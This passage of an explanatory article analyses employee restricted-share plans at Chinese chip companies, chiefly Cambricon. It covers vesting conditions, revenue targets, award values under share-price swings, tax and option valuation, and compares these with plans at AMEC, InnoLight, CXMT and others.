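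The personal factor depends on the employee's performance rating. It is 100% for the top two grades, 5 and 4, then 80% for a 3, 50% for a 2.2, 30% for a 2.1 and zero for a 1. Most people will probably get a high factor, since about five in six recipients earned the full amount in the 2026 release from the earlier plan.

The formula is:

shares received = planned shares × company factor × personal factor

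Suppose an engineer who took part in the 2023 plan has an award of 4,000 shares. Half of them, 2,000, are due to vest after 24 months. Cambricon's revenue for 2026 and 2027 totals 36 billion yuan, between the trigger and the target, so the company factor is 80%. Her rating is 3, so her personal factor is also 80%. She can buy 2,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,280 shares, for 960,000 yuan. The other 720 lapse, and she cannot earn them back with a better rating the following year.

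The senior group must also pass a profit test. For their first instalment, net profit in 2027 must be at least 300% higher than in 2025, or four times as large. For the second, profit in 2028 must be at least 500% higher, or six times as large. If profit falls short, the company factor halves. If revenue were above the trigger, as in the engineer's example, but profit were too low, an executive's company factor would be 40%. Even with a top rating, she could buy only 12,000 of the 30,000 shares due.

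Cambricon measures this profit before share-based payment expense, so the cost of the awards does not reduce the profit used to judge the executives. 寒武纪's *2025年度业绩快报公告* (2026) reports net profit of 2.06 billion yuan for 2025. On that base, the executives would need about 8.2 billion yuan in 2027 and 12.4 billion in 2028. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because the actual base also excludes share-based payment expense.

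The profit test is probably easier than the revenue test. In the first nine months of 2026, Cambricon earned 3.72 billion yuan on revenue of 9.53 billion, a margin of 39%. If it reached the first two revenue targets exactly, 2027 revenue would be 27 billion, and a profit of 8.2 billion would require a margin of about 31%. The profit test would matter more if revenue only just reached the trigger. Revenue would then be 13.5 billion in 2026 and 18.9 billion in 2027, and the same profit would require a margin of nearly 44%.

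Chinese rules require performance conditions for directors and senior managers, but Cambricon applies the revenue condition to everyone. Junior engineers' awards therefore depend on results they can do little to influence.

### How hard the targets are

To make the plan easier to judge, the next table converts its targets into the revenue Cambricon needs each year, assuming it only just met the previous target. Its revenue in 2025 was 6.5 billion yuan.

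| Year | Revenue needed (billion yuan) | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13.5 | 108% |
| 2027 | 27.0 | 100% |
| 2028 | 59.5 | 120% |

Cambricon's revenue must roughly double in both 2026 and 2027, then more than double in 2028. Revenue in 2028 alone would have to be about nine times the 2025 figure. Growth would have to be fastest in the last year, although it usually slows as a company gets larger. Cambricon grew faster in 2025, by 453%, but from revenue of only 1.17 billion yuan.

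Cambricon's 2026 revenue target is within reach. Revenue was 5.996 billion yuan in the first half and 3.531 billion in the third quarter, so the company needs another 3.97 billion in the fourth, about 12.5% more than in the third. Revenue rose 13.5% between the second quarter and the third, according to 天极网's *寒武纪披露2026三季报* (2026). The same percentage rise in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about 13.53 billion, just above the target. Cambricon will almost certainly reach the trigger, which requires only 1.27 billion in the fourth quarter.

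Cambricon appears confident. In October it repeated its aim of at least 13.5 billion yuan in revenue for 2026, even though the plan includes a note that the targets are neither forecasts nor promises to investors. The aim was not especially ambitious when the board set it, since 陈 and 李 (2025) had already forecast 2026 revenue of 13.53 billion yuan in *2025年三季报业绩点评*, an October 2025 report for Soochow Securities.

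But this first target decides only 30% of the newcomers' awards. It doesn't directly affect the awards of the other 700 people, which depend on how fast revenue grows afterwards. The table below shows how much of the whole award would vest for an employee with top ratings who is not in the senior group. It assumes that Cambricon's revenue is exactly 13.5 billion yuan in 2026, then grows at the same rate in 2027 and 2028.

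| Annual growth in 2027 and 2028 | Three-year revenue (billion yuan) | Newcomer receives | Earlier participant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.1 | 54% | 40% |
| 80% | 81.5 | 86% | 80% |
| 100% | 94.5 | 92% | 90% |
| 110% | 101.4 | 100% | 100% |

The trigger makes the plan considerably more generous than the target of 100 billion yuan suggests. Participants would receive 80% of the last instalment if revenue grew by about 78% a year, but none of it if revenue grew by 50% a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would also miss the 2027 trigger, and earlier participants would receive nothing.

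Analysts' revenue forecasts for 2027 have differed widely. 陈 and 李 forecast 23 billion yuan, which would bring the two-year total to 36.5 billion and earn employees 80% of the second-stage shares. In February 2026, 张, 林 and 王 (2026), analysts at Huatai Securities, forecast 16.9 billion for 2026 and 40.8 billion for 2027, which together are well above the two-year target. Their 2026 forecast now looks much too high, because Cambricon would need 7.3 billion in the fourth quarter to reach it, more than twice its third-quarter revenue.

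Third-quarter results disappointed investors for the same reason. Revenue rose 104% from a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan, but analysts had expected about 6.26 billion. Bloomberg attributed the gap to limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory chips, according to Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期* (2026). *Chart of the Day* (Ge, 2026) reported that the shares closed at 913 yuan on 27 October, still above the grant price.

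If supply is the main limit, the targets depend heavily on factories that Cambricon does not own. Demand appears strong. ByteDance, Cambricon's largest internet customer, had ordered 200,000 chips in advance, according to a Caixin report that 聯合新聞網 relayed. But Chinese AI chip companies generally were short of factory capacity and got too few working chips from each batch. Cambricon's year-on-year growth slowed from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second before picking up again in the third.

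Cambricon's inventory of materials and chips is the best reason to expect faster growth. It had reached 11.67 billion yuan by the end of September, more than the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Companies record inventory at cost, so it could bring in considerably more than that if Cambricon can turn it into finished chips and sell them. It could also lose value if memory remains scarce or customers prefer newer designs.

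Competition will make the 2028 target harder to meet. Alibaba and Baidu now mass-produce their own AI chips and are preparing to list their chip businesses. Four other Chinese makers of AI processors have gone public since December 2025. All of these companies want the same scarce factory capacity, and Cambricon needs much more of it to earn 59.5 billion yuan in one year.

In October, investors were discussing a rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027. Chen Tianshi replied that the company had never given anyone such a figure, according to IT之家. Employees therefore have no official shipment forecast to compare with the later targets. Even an engineer who designs a better chip and earns the top rating every year can lose the last 40% or 50% of her award if factories cannot make enough of the chips.

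## What an award is worth to an engineer when the share price moves

The Next Web's average of 5.57 million yuan for the 124 employees who qualified for shares in July 2026 matches Cambricon's closing price on 17 August:

597,639 shares × 1,156 yuan ÷ 124 people = 5.57 million yuan

The employees pay 49.40 yuan for each share, or about 238,000 yuan per person, so the average gain is 5.33 million yuan before tax.

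The executives' larger awards raise that average. Under the vesting notice from 寒武纪, each of the six executives receives 11,920 shares, a gain of about 13.2 million yuan. The other 118 people average about 4,460 shares each, a gain of 4.9 million yuan. These shares are the first 40% of an award made in 2024, and more can vest in 2027 and 2028.

The figure also depends heavily on the day. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit* (2026) gives a record close of 1,595.55 yuan on 30 June. At that price, the same shares were worth 7.69 million yuan per person. At one point on 3 November, they were worth 3.82 million yuan.

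### Income tax on the gain

Employees owe income tax on the gain, but Cambricon's plans do not state the rates. Under China's 2018 Individual Income Tax Law, rates rise in steps from 3% to 45%, and the top rate applies to annual income above 960,000 yuan. The finance ministry lets employees of listed companies apply this scale to share awards separately from their salaries, a concession that it extended in 2023 to the end of 2027. On those rules, the tax on the average gain is roughly:

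5.33 million × 45% − 181,920 yuan = 2.22 million yuan

The 181,920 yuan deduction accounts for the lower tax rates on the first 960,000 yuan. The employee keeps about 3.12 million yuan, a little over half of the reported 5.57 million.

The tax generally depends on the share price on the day of vesting, not on what the employee later gets for the shares. According to the Chambers guide, she can wait up to 36 months to pay. The delay makes it easier to keep the shares, but she bears the loss if they fall. If an employee with the average holding had received her shares when they traded at 1,156 yuan and still had them on 3 November, when they traded at about 792, she would have been left with about 1.36 million yuan after the purchase cost and the tax. Below about 510 yuan a share, she would have lost money overall.

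Waiting has also been very profitable. In June 2025, 650 people collected an average of 3,738 shares each from the first grant under Cambricon's 2023 plan. Cambricon bought back shares around that time at an average of 548.13 yuan, according to 寒武纪, so the average award was worth about 2 million yuan. Someone who kept that many shares had about 5,570 after the free share issue of 2026, worth 5.4 million yuan in late November.

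### The 2026 award at different share prices

The 944 people in the August 2026 grant must pay 750 yuan a share, which makes their gain much more sensitive to the share price. The average employee outside the executive group was granted about 3,880 shares. The table shows what her gain before tax would have been if she could have bought and sold them all on each date, although none can vest before August 2027.

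| Date in 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Gain on 3,880 shares (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July, plan announced | 1,128 at the close | 1.47 |
| 17 August, shares granted | 1,156 at the close | 1.58 |
| 26 October | 968 at the close | 0.85 |
| 3 November | 791.93 during trading | 0.16 |
| 12 November | 991.36 during trading | 0.94 |
| 24 November | 970 at the close | 0.85 |
| 27 November | 1,093.91 during trading | 1.33 |

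The shares fell below 1,000 yuan on 20 August, three days after the grant (第一财经, *寒武纪股价跌破1000元*, 2026). At 1,000 yuan, the average gain was 0.97 million yuan, more than a third lower than on the day of the grant.

The shares kept falling in October. Quarterly results were a record, but investors had expected much higher revenue, and the shares closed at 968 yuan on 26 October, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Eight days later, 中金在线's *快讯：科创50盘中跌近3% 寒武纪跌超8% 市值击穿5000亿大关* (2026) put the price at 791.93 yuan, about half the June peak.

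Between the grant and that low point, the share price fell by 31%, but the gain on the 2026 award fell by 90%, because the gain is only the part of the price above 750 yuan. For an executive with 60,000 shares, it shrank from 24.4 million yuan to 2.5 million. At a price of 1,156 yuan, the gain is 406 yuan a share, so a 10% fall in the price, or about 116 yuan, cuts the gain by more than a quarter. At 970 yuan, a 10% fall cuts it by 44%.

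The award came close to being underwater. 金融界's *半导体股全线下跌，寒武纪跌超10%，长鑫科技跌超6%* (2026) reported a fall of more than 10% during trading on 3 November, which implies a price just under 775 yuan, about 3% above the grant price. That is the lowest reported price since the grant, though a full record of daily lows might include a lower one. Zheng reports that the shares had fallen as low as 658.72 yuan on 31 March, four months before Cambricon announced the plan.

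The recovery was nearly as fast. On 12 November the shares traded at 991.36 yuan (易, 2026, *直线拉升！寒武纪涨超10%*). They passed 1,000 yuan later that day but closed at about 973, up 8.11% (金融界, 2026, *突发！寒武纪盘中股价冲上1000元！*). On 27 November they jumped 16% to 1,093.91 yuan during trading (郑, 2026, *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上*). They had last closed above 1,000 yuan in September.

Cambricon's fall was part of a much wider one. Companies in three technology-heavy share indexes lost a combined $1.7 trillion in market value between the end of June and late November, according to Bloomberg's Yu and Hsu in *China's $1.7 trillion AI rout turns once-hot tech trade into a losing bet*. Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and shares were expensive enough to fall a long way. The US government had also drafted rules to stop Chinese companies renting advanced processors in overseas data centres. The ChiNext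 index was down 31% for the year, but Cambricon, at 970 yuan on 24 November, was still up about 4%. The selling continued into December, and on the 4th the ChiNext fell another 4.5% and Zhongji InnoLight 9.1%, according to City News Service's *China Stocks End Lower Amid Global Storms Swirling Over Technology Industry*.

### Finding the money to buy the shares

An employee has to pay 2.91 million yuan for an average award before collecting any of this gain. Someone who took part in the 2023 plan would pay in two instalments of about 1.46 million yuan each. A newcomer with the same number of shares would pay 873,000 yuan twice and then 1.16 million. The 118 people outside the executive group who qualified in July needed an average of about 220,000 yuan for their shares.

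Most employees can sell as soon as they receive the shares, so they may need the money for only a few weeks. Selling should be easy, since investors traded roughly 14 billion yuan of Cambricon shares on 24 November, judging by figures in 东方财富网's *寒武纪今日大宗交易折价成交10.93万股 成交额8492.61万元* (2026). An engineer selling 1,940 shares, worth 1.9 million yuan, would hardly affect the price. The seller of a much larger block (109,300 shares) accepted 777 yuan each that day, 19.9% below the closing price.

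Engineers risk a fall in the share price between paying for their shares and selling them. In 2025 Cambricon's board approved the first instalment under the 2023 plan on 30 May, and employees received their shares on 25 June. Even a week's gap can matter. An engineer who paid for 1,940 shares at the end of trading on 26 October would have expected a gain of about 423,000 yuan. Eight days later the expected gain was 81,000 yuan. If the price had fallen to 700 yuan, she would have lost 97,000 yuan on shares bought with savings or a loan.

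The engineer also cannot choose the day an instalment is handled, because Cambricon handles each one for everyone together. If the share price is below what she must pay for the shares when the year-long window opens, the company can wait to see whether the price recovers.

### Why time makes an award more valuable

An award with years left to run is worth more than the gain at today's price, because the employee benefits if the shares rise but does not have to buy them if they fall.

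Suppose Cambricon's shares will trade at either 1,700 or 556 yuan in two years, with an equal chance of each. The average is 1,128 yuan, the actual price on 28 July. At 1,700 yuan, the engineer gains 950 yuan a share. At 556, she lets the award lapse and gains nothing. Her average gain is 475 yuan, compared with 378 if she could buy and sell immediately at 1,128. Her right to let the award lapse is worth more when the two possible prices are further apart.

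The Black-Scholes model applies the same idea to a continuous range of future prices:

value = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the market price, K the grant price, T the waiting time in years and r the interest rate on safe government bonds. Volatility, σ, measures how widely the price swings. At a volatility of 42%, the price would end a year within roughly 42% of its starting level about two times in three. N is the standard normal distribution, which is used to convert d₁ and d₂ into probabilities.

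For its estimate on 28 July, Cambricon used a market price of 1,128 yuan and assumed no dividends. The table shows the other inputs and, in the last column, the formula's result.

| Waiting time | Volatility | Interest rate | Value per share (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 44.1% | 1.15% | 423 |
| 24 months | 42.0% | 1.27% | 468 |
| 36 months | 38.4% | 1.28% | 494 |

These values agree with Cambricon's own estimate for the whole grant, which works out to about 478 yuan a share. By that estimate, the average award was worth 1.86 million yuan, compared with an immediate gain of 1.47 million.

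The two-year right is worth about 90 yuan more than the immediate gain of 378 yuan. Roughly 19 yuan of the difference comes from interest, because the employee keeps her 750 yuan for another two years. The other 71 yuan or so comes from her freedom not to buy.

Time adds most to an award's value when the share price is near the grant price. On 3 November, the share price was 791.93 yuan, so the immediate gain was 42 yuan a share. But with the same volatility and interest rate, the two-year instalment is worth about 200 yuan a share in the model. Even at 700 yuan, below the grant price, it would have been worth about 143 yuan. An engineer who looks only at the current price may give up more than she realises by leaving.

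The model's estimates for Cambricon could be too low because the company used the volatility of a semiconductor index. One company's shares usually swing more than an index, where some companies' rises partly offset others' falls. If Cambricon's volatility were 60%, the value of the two-year right on 28 July would be about 540 yuan rather than 468.

But other omissions make the model overstate what an award is worth to an engineer. Cambricon's employees cannot sell or pledge their awards, whereas an investor can sell a traded option at any time. An engineer also depends on Cambricon for her salary, so a bad year for the company may hurt both her pay and her award. And the value per share leaves out the chance that she resigns or that the company misses its revenue targets. Cambricon accounts for these separately by revising the number of shares it expects to vest.

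Missed targets and a low share price are likely to occur at the same time. After the disappointing third-quarter results, the shares fell from 968 yuan to 913 in a day, and the later targets became harder to reach.

Morningstar's *688256*, an analysis page named after Cambricon's stock code, called the shares of Chinese AI chip designers "grossly overvalued" on 3 December and forecast that Cambricon's revenue would grow by an average of 89% a year to 2028. At exactly that rate each year, three-year revenue would be about 79 billion yuan, just short of the 80 billion needed for any of the last instalment to vest. Slightly faster growth in 2026 would close the gap. If Morningstar is right about both growth and the share price, many employees could lose half of their award while the other half falls in value.

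### Why Cambricon cannot lower the price

The plan protects shareholders by banning cuts to the grant price after approval. If the company could cut the price when the shares fell, employees would gain from any rise without sharing shareholders' losses. Employees could also expect another cut after the next fall, which would weaken their incentive to prevent that fall. Without the ban, Cambricon's board would be considerably tempted to cut the price, because three of its nine directors have awards themselves.

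Cambricon says in its plan summary that what employees earn will depend on the company's results and share price.

Issues of free shares are different, because they lower the market price without making anyone poorer. Suppose Cambricon's shares trade at 1,000 yuan and the company gives shareholders one free share for each share they own. There are now twice as many shares in the same company, so each should trade at about 500 yuan. Without an adjustment, an employee with a grant price of 750 yuan would lose her gain of 250 yuan a share, and her award would be underwater. The plan therefore halves her grant price to 375 yuan and doubles her number of shares, which keeps her gain for each original share at 2 × (500 − 375), or 250 yuan.

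The ban can hurt the company, because a market-wide fall can wipe out the gain on an award even if the engineers have done excellent work, and rivals can then recruit them more cheaply. Cambricon could respond by paying cash or proposing a new plan at a lower price. Shareholders would have to approve a new plan, so they could weigh the cost of the new shares against the risk of losing staff.

### The older awards at 49.40 yuan

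For now, Cambricon's older awards probably do more to keep experienced staff. Just before the July vesting, employees had about 7.1 million unvested shares under the 2023 plan, each priced at 49.40 yuan. Cambricon's adjustment notice lists 5.55 million from the first grant and 1.55 million from the second. At most about 6.5 million remained unvested after the vesting.

At 970 yuan a share, the gain on those 6.5 million shares is about 6.0 billion yuan, nearly seven times the 880 million yuan gain on the 4 million shares granted in August 2026. At the 3 November price of 791.93 yuan, the gain on the older shares was 4.8 billion yuan, about 29 times the 168 million yuan on the newer ones. The share price would have to fall about 95% from 970 yuan to eliminate the gain on the older shares.

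The difference for an individual is just as large. The 650 people who collected the first instalment in 2025 have an average of about 8,500 unvested shares each from the first grant. At 970 yuan a share, each would gain roughly 7.9 million yuan, compared with 0.85 million from an average 2026 award. An employee would need about 420,000 yuan to buy 8,500 shares at the old price, which would also be far easier to raise.

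Cambricon has already met all the revenue conditions for the second grant under its 2023 plan, so employees in that grant need only stay and earn good ratings. The last instalment requires revenue of 4.6 billion yuan over the three years from 2024 to 2026, and the company had reached 7.67 billion by the end of 2025.

But the second grant's last instalment vests between September 2027 and September 2028, while the 2026 award lasts until 2029 or 2030. The 2026 award will matter more to these employees as they collect the cheaper shares from their older awards.

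The fall in the share price most reduces the incentive to stay at Cambricon for the 244 newcomers in the August grant, because they hold no awards priced at 49.40 yuan. On 3 November the gain on an average award was about 163,000 yuan, spread over three instalments. An engineer earning 649,500 yuan, the average salary advertised for chiplet work, could nearly match that gain within a year by moving to a rival for 20% more pay.

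## How the other companies' schemes differ

Cambricon's plan gives large awards to many of its employees, which few other companies do. AMEC gives almost every employee a small award. Zhongji InnoLight has made much larger awards to small groups. The founder of the memory chipmaker CXMT has promised staff half of the shares he was awarded.

### AMEC

On 23 April 2026, AMEC (中微公司) granted 7 million Type II restricted shares to 3,049 people at 200 yuan each, according to its grant notice, *关于向2026年限制性股票激励计划激励对象首次授予限制性股票的公告* (2026). The grant price was 36.5% below that day's closing price of 315.05 yuan. Cambricon's discount was almost the same, at 35%. AMEC will issue new shares for the awards and is also reserving 1.2 million shares.

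The 97.33% coverage figure comes from the plan AMEC announced on 31 March, which had 3,061 recipients and implies a workforce of about 3,145. Twelve recipients then left the company or turned down their awards, according to a separate notice (中微公司, 2026), so the actual grant went to just under 97% of the workforce. AMEC divided the twelve allocations among the remaining recipients based on their length of service, the importance of their jobs and their performance.

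AMEC's notice names 13 directors, senior managers and core technical staff, who together receive 8% of the shares. Yin Zhiyao, the chairman and general manager, receives the largest award, 100,000 shares. Unlike Cambricon's scheme, AMEC's includes foreign nationals, and the 13 include citizens of Singapore and the United States. The other 3,036 people receive an average of 2,121 shares each. On the day of the grant, the gain on that average award was 244,000 yuan, compared with 1.58 million yuan for an employee outside the executive group at Cambricon.

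AMEC's smaller awards are also much easier to pay for. The shares vest in four equal parts, 12, 24, 36 and 48 months after the grant. An employee with the average award needs about 106,000 yuan for each part, or 424,000 yuan in all, compared with 2.9 million yuan at Cambricon.

The company's results and the employee's own rating can both reduce the number of shares that vest, but the grant notice does not give the required levels. AMEC's 2023 plan compared the company's cumulative revenue in each year from 2023 to 2026 with its revenue in 2022.

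AMEC has widened its coverage with each plan. It gave awards to 1,361 people under its 2023 plan and to 1,791 in the first grant of its 2024 plan. At least 1,258 of the people in the 2026 grant were not in that 2024 grant, though some may have received reserved shares later. All three plans release shares over four years, so an engineer in all three has shares due every year until 2030.

As at Cambricon, employees pay much less for shares under the older awards. The price under the 2024 plan is 75.50 yuan a share, according to 中微公司's *关于公司2024年限制性股票激励计划第二个归属期符合归属条件的公告* (2026). In April 2026 employees qualified for the second instalment, 1.93 million shares, which was a quarter of the award. At AMEC's closing price on 23 April, the gain on that instalment was about 463 million yuan, or at least 259,000 yuan for each recipient on average. The average gain on the whole 2026 award was about the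 same, at 264,000 yuan including the executives' shares.

Anyone comparing the 200-yuan grant price with a later share price needs to check for an adjustment. 中微公司's summary of its 2025 annual report includes a proposal to pay a dividend of 0.35 yuan a share and give shareholders 4.9 free shares for every 10 they own. Under the usual formula, which Cambricon also uses, that would lower the grant price to:

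(200 − 0.35) ÷ 1.49 = 134 yuan

The average award would grow from 2,121 shares to about 3,160, and the market price would fall in the same proportion, from 315 yuan to about 211. A reader who still used the 200-yuan grant price would wrongly conclude that the award had lost nearly all its value.

### Zhongji InnoLight

The Next Web reported that InnoLight (中际旭创) had allotted 2.48 million shares to 99 people. *Китайские производители чипов включают в программы акций до 97% сотрудников* (2026), a Russian account of the same article, puts the average gain at more than 26 million yuan, nearly five times the average for Cambricon's 124 employees.

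These shares very probably came from the vesting of an old award. A gain of 26 million yuan would be hard to explain with a new grant. The shares average 25,051 per person, and InnoLight's shares closed at 1,076.94 yuan on 27 July, according to 鉅亨網's *光模組龍頭中際旭創赴港上市 定價980港元 創7年最大規模IPO*. If employees had to pay half of that price, the usual minimum for a new award, their average gain would be about 13.5 million yuan. With a grant price of about 35 yuan, the reported figure works:

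2,480,000 shares × (1,076.94 − 35) yuan ÷ 99 people = 26.1 million yuan

InnoLight's third share plan, which dates from 2023, has a price of that size. The 2.48 million shares most likely came from the second instalment of its first grant. Zhongji Innolight's *Announcement on the Results of the Second Vesting Period* (2026), published on 20 April, reported that the instalment was complete. The calculation cannot show whether The Next Web's figure of "more than 26 million" yuan subtracts what employees paid, because the shares were worth about 27 million yuan per person before that payment, which also fits the figure.

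On this reading, the employees had earned their shares over a period that began well before the summer of 2026. Under the third plan, the second instalment is 25% of the award and another 55% is due later, so the 99 people would still have a strong reason to stay.

In June 2026, a different group of 69 people collected a total of 324,500 reserved shares under the same plan, at 35.16 yuan each. InnoLight had awarded the shares in November 2024 to recipients who included core business staff and middle managers in the United States, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. At the 4 June closing price of 1,280 yuan, the average gain was about 5.85 million yuan per person. According to 财联社's *人均浮盈超580万元，中际旭创69名员工解锁低价筹码* (2026), some investors compared the award to everyone winning a 5 million yuan lottery prize.

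范 and 薄 (2026) reported in *中际旭创员工激励股票将解禁上市，人均浮盈超580万元！* that InnoLight has run share plans since 2017. Some awards went to small groups. In May 2025, for example, 19 people received 559,440 shares under the second plan, an average of more than 29,000 each, according to 中际旭创's *关于公司第二期限制性股票激励计划预留部分第三个归属期归属结果暨股份上市公告* (2025).

InnoLight gives shares to many more people than those 99. In June 2026, 734 people received the first instalment under its fourth plan, which dates from 2025. They got 1.31 million shares at 52.10 yuan each, or about 1,784 shares per person. At the closing price of 1,130 yuan on 1 June, the average gain was 1.92 million yuan per person.

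That instalment was 15% of the award. A further 25% vests after 24 months, then 30% after 36 months and 30% after 48. The average recipient had about 10,100 shares still to vest, which would bring a gain of 10.9 million yuan at the same price.

Little of this gain came from the discount. Most came from the rise in the share price, which no one could have counted on when the plan began. InnoLight's *第四期限制性股票激励计划（草案）* (中际旭创, 2025) set the price at 54 yuan, half the recent market price, and the company later adjusted it to 52.10. If employees had paid the full market price, about 104 yuan a share, they would have gained 1,026 yuan a share, only about 5% less than they did.

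InnoLight's performance conditions have also become easy to meet. The fourth plan set the following targets for total revenue since the start of 2025.

| Period | Revenue target (billion yuan) | Revenue needed in the last year, if the previous target was only just met |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31 | 31 |
| 2025–26 | 70 | 39 |
| 2025–27 | 117 | 47 |

InnoLight's revenue was about 23.9 billion yuan in 2024, so these targets originally required growth of roughly 30%, 26% and 21%. But revenue reached 38.24 billion yuan in 2025, so InnoLight could meet the 2026 target even if revenue fell by 17%, and the 2027 target with growth of about 2% a year. Its profit and profit margin for the first quarter of 2026 imply revenue of at least 17.7 billion yuan, more than half of the full-year target.

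The third plan's conditions are looser still. For staff outside InnoLight's Suzhou subsidiary, the company needed 33 billion yuan in revenue or 5.66 billion yuan in net profit over 2024 and 2025 together. It passed both targets in 2025 alone.

An engineer at InnoLight who stays and performs well can therefore be fairly sure of receiving her shares, but an engineer at Cambricon cannot, because the company has to meet much steeper revenue targets.

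### CXMT

CXMT (長鑫科技) makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers. Its founder and chairman, Zhu Yiming, received 1.54 billion shares through a partnership before the company listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. He has pledged half of them, 767.9 million, to employees of CXMT and its subsidiaries, and has excluded himself from the distribution.

CXMT's staff will have to wait much longer than staff at the other companies. Distribution can begin in July 2029, 36 months after the listing. 聯合新聞網's *長鑫科技董座自掏7.68億股激勵員工 市值162億創A股史上最大* reports that CXMT's prospectus requires half of the shares to reach employees within the following five calendar years and the rest within ten. Some shares might therefore not arrive until 2039.

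CXMT can give employees units in the partnership, or sell shares and pass the proceeds on to them. The prospectus also provides for staff to pay for their awards, and any such payments, after costs and taxes, must go towards further staff awards. CXMT will issue no new shares for the scheme, so it will not dilute people who buy shares after the listing.

The pledge has become much more valuable since Zhu made it. It was worth less than $1 billion when CXMT published the prospectus in May, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Before the listing, 聯合新聞網 estimated its value at 16.2 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion), assuming the whole company would be worth 1.5 trillion yuan. After the first day of trading, the pledged shares were worth about $5.6 billion, or 40% of Zhu's fortune, Dina reported. *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers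 are ready* (Ang, 2026) reports that they rose further that week.

CXMT had 19,298 employees at the end of 2025. An equal split would give each of them about 39,800 shares, worth:

$5.6 billion ÷ 19,298 = about $290,000

That is close to 2 million yuan, but it is not a reliable guide to what any employee will receive. CXMT has not disclosed how many people will share the award. If it gave the shares only to its 6,259 research and development staff, the average would be about $895,000. The workforce will have changed by 2029, and some recipients may not have joined yet. The share price could be far higher or lower by then, and employees may have to pay part of the shares' value.

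The uncertainty probably makes the pledge less effective at keeping a particular engineer. An AMEC engineer knows how many shares she has, what they will cost and when each part vests, so she can work out what she would lose by accepting another job. A CXMT engineer knows only that she may receive part of a large pool. But CXMT can use the pool to reward people who become important years from now, without asking shareholders for more shares.

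### Unitree and ByteDance

Employees of the robot maker Unitree acquired shares before the company listed. They did so through an employee shareholding platform, a partnership that owns company shares on behalf of its members. The value of their holdings roughly halved after Unitree listed in August 2026.

A fall of that size affects a shareholder differently from someone waiting for a restricted share to vest. If an employee paid the equivalent of 10 yuan a share through a platform and the price drops from 200 yuan to 100, her gain falls from 190 yuan to 90. A later recruit with a restricted share priced at 110 yuan would lose her whole gain of 90 yuan, but she could let the award lapse without losing any money of her own. The platform member has already paid, so she would lose money if the price fell below 10 yuan. Early staff at a company that later lists successfully usually paid little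 enough to make this unlikely.

ByteDance is still unlisted, and in 2026 it offered its Seed researchers a stake in the AI business alone. Staff around the world could buy units tied to Doubao, its AI model business, for $13 each, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ot.gr. These were ByteDance's first shares linked to a single business, and their price had risen about 30% from about $10 at the end of 2025. The Financial Times regarded the price as low compared with the valuations of rival AI developers, which would leave room for a large gain. But the units have no public market, so researchers can cash in that gain only if ByteDance or another buyer will buy them. One advantage for the researchers over ordinary ByteDance shares is that the units' value depends more directly on the models they build.

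### Broad and selective plans

Smaller chip companies are useful for comparison because they publish the same basic facts about their plans. Five of them announced plans between June and August 2026, covering from 15% to 96% of staff. Fortior (峰岹科技) designs chips that control electric motors, and Focuslight (炬光科技) makes lasers and optical parts. Novosense (纳芯微) designs analogue chips, Chipown (芯朋微) designs power chips, and Actions Technology (炬芯科技) designs audio chips.

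The figures for these companies come from Fortior Technology's *Proposed Adoption of the 2026 A Share Restricted Share Incentive Scheme* (2026), 纳芯微's *2026年A股限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), and the 2026 plan summaries of 炬光科技, 芯朋微 and 炬芯科技.

| Company | People in the first grant | Percentage of workforce | Whole plan as a percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMEC | 3,049 | 97% | 1.31% |
| Fortior | 301 | 95.6% | 1.74% |
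| Cambricon | 944 | 85.3% | 0.80% |
| Focuslight | 603 | 61.8% | 2.77% |
| Novosense | 528 | 39.3% | 0.29% |
| Chipown | 100 | 23.4% | 3.17% |
| Actions | 59 | 14.9% | 0.75% |

The proportion of employees a plan covers is a poor guide to how many shares the company sets aside. Chipown's plan is the largest relative to the company's size, although it covers fewer than a quarter of employees. Novosense's plan covers a larger proportion of its workforce but offers a percentage stake less than a tenth as large as Chipown's.

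Individual awards are much larger at Chipown than at Novosense. Chipown's 100 recipients were awarded an average of 35,000 shares each at 60 yuan, so the average recipient would pay 2.1 million yuan to take them all. Novosense's average award is 881 shares at 139.87 yuan, which would cost about 123,000 yuan. If both companies had set the grant price at exactly half the market price, recipients' initial gains would equal those sums. Novosense's plan excludes directors and senior managers, so executives' awards do not raise its average.

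Granting shares to nearly everyone leaves less for each person. If AMEC had divided the same 7 million shares among 15% of its staff, about 470 people, they would have received an average of roughly 14,800 each. The gain on the day of the grant would have been 1.7 million yuan per person instead of 264,000. A rival recruiting one of them would have had to offer much more to make up for the shares they would lose by leaving.

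The other 85% would have forfeited nothing under the 2026 plan if they left. A selective plan requires managers to identify the right people early, which is difficult because chip engineers take years to mature. It may also cause resentment, since colleagues can see who is missing from the list posted inside the company.

A broad plan can give some employees far more shares than others. AMEC gave four of its core technical staff between 10,980 and 12,930 shares each, five or six times the average for employees not named in the notice, and gave a fifth member of that staff 50,000. InnoLight achieves a similar result through separate plans, with large awards for small groups and smaller awards for more than 700 people. Both approaches let a company give the most shares to the engineers who would be hardest to replace while still giving many others a reason to stay.

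The descriptions of recipients in company documents do little to distinguish these designs. Fortior describes its participants as directors, senior managers, core technical personnel and "technical (business) backbones", a literal translation of a Chinese term for key staff. They make up 301 of its 315 employees and include the chairman, Bi Lei, and the chief technology officer, Bi Chao, who both belong to the group that controls the company. Fortior argues that their leadership and technical work justify the awards. But awards to controlling owners probably do little to retain them, because they already have strong reasons to stay.

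Coverage also falls as a company hires, unless it has reserved enough shares for new staff. AMEC has reserved enough for about 520 average-sized awards, and Cambricon has reserved enough for about 236. Fortior has reserved only 30,000 shares, enough for four. Novosense has no reserve, so it would need a new plan to offer shares to later recruits.

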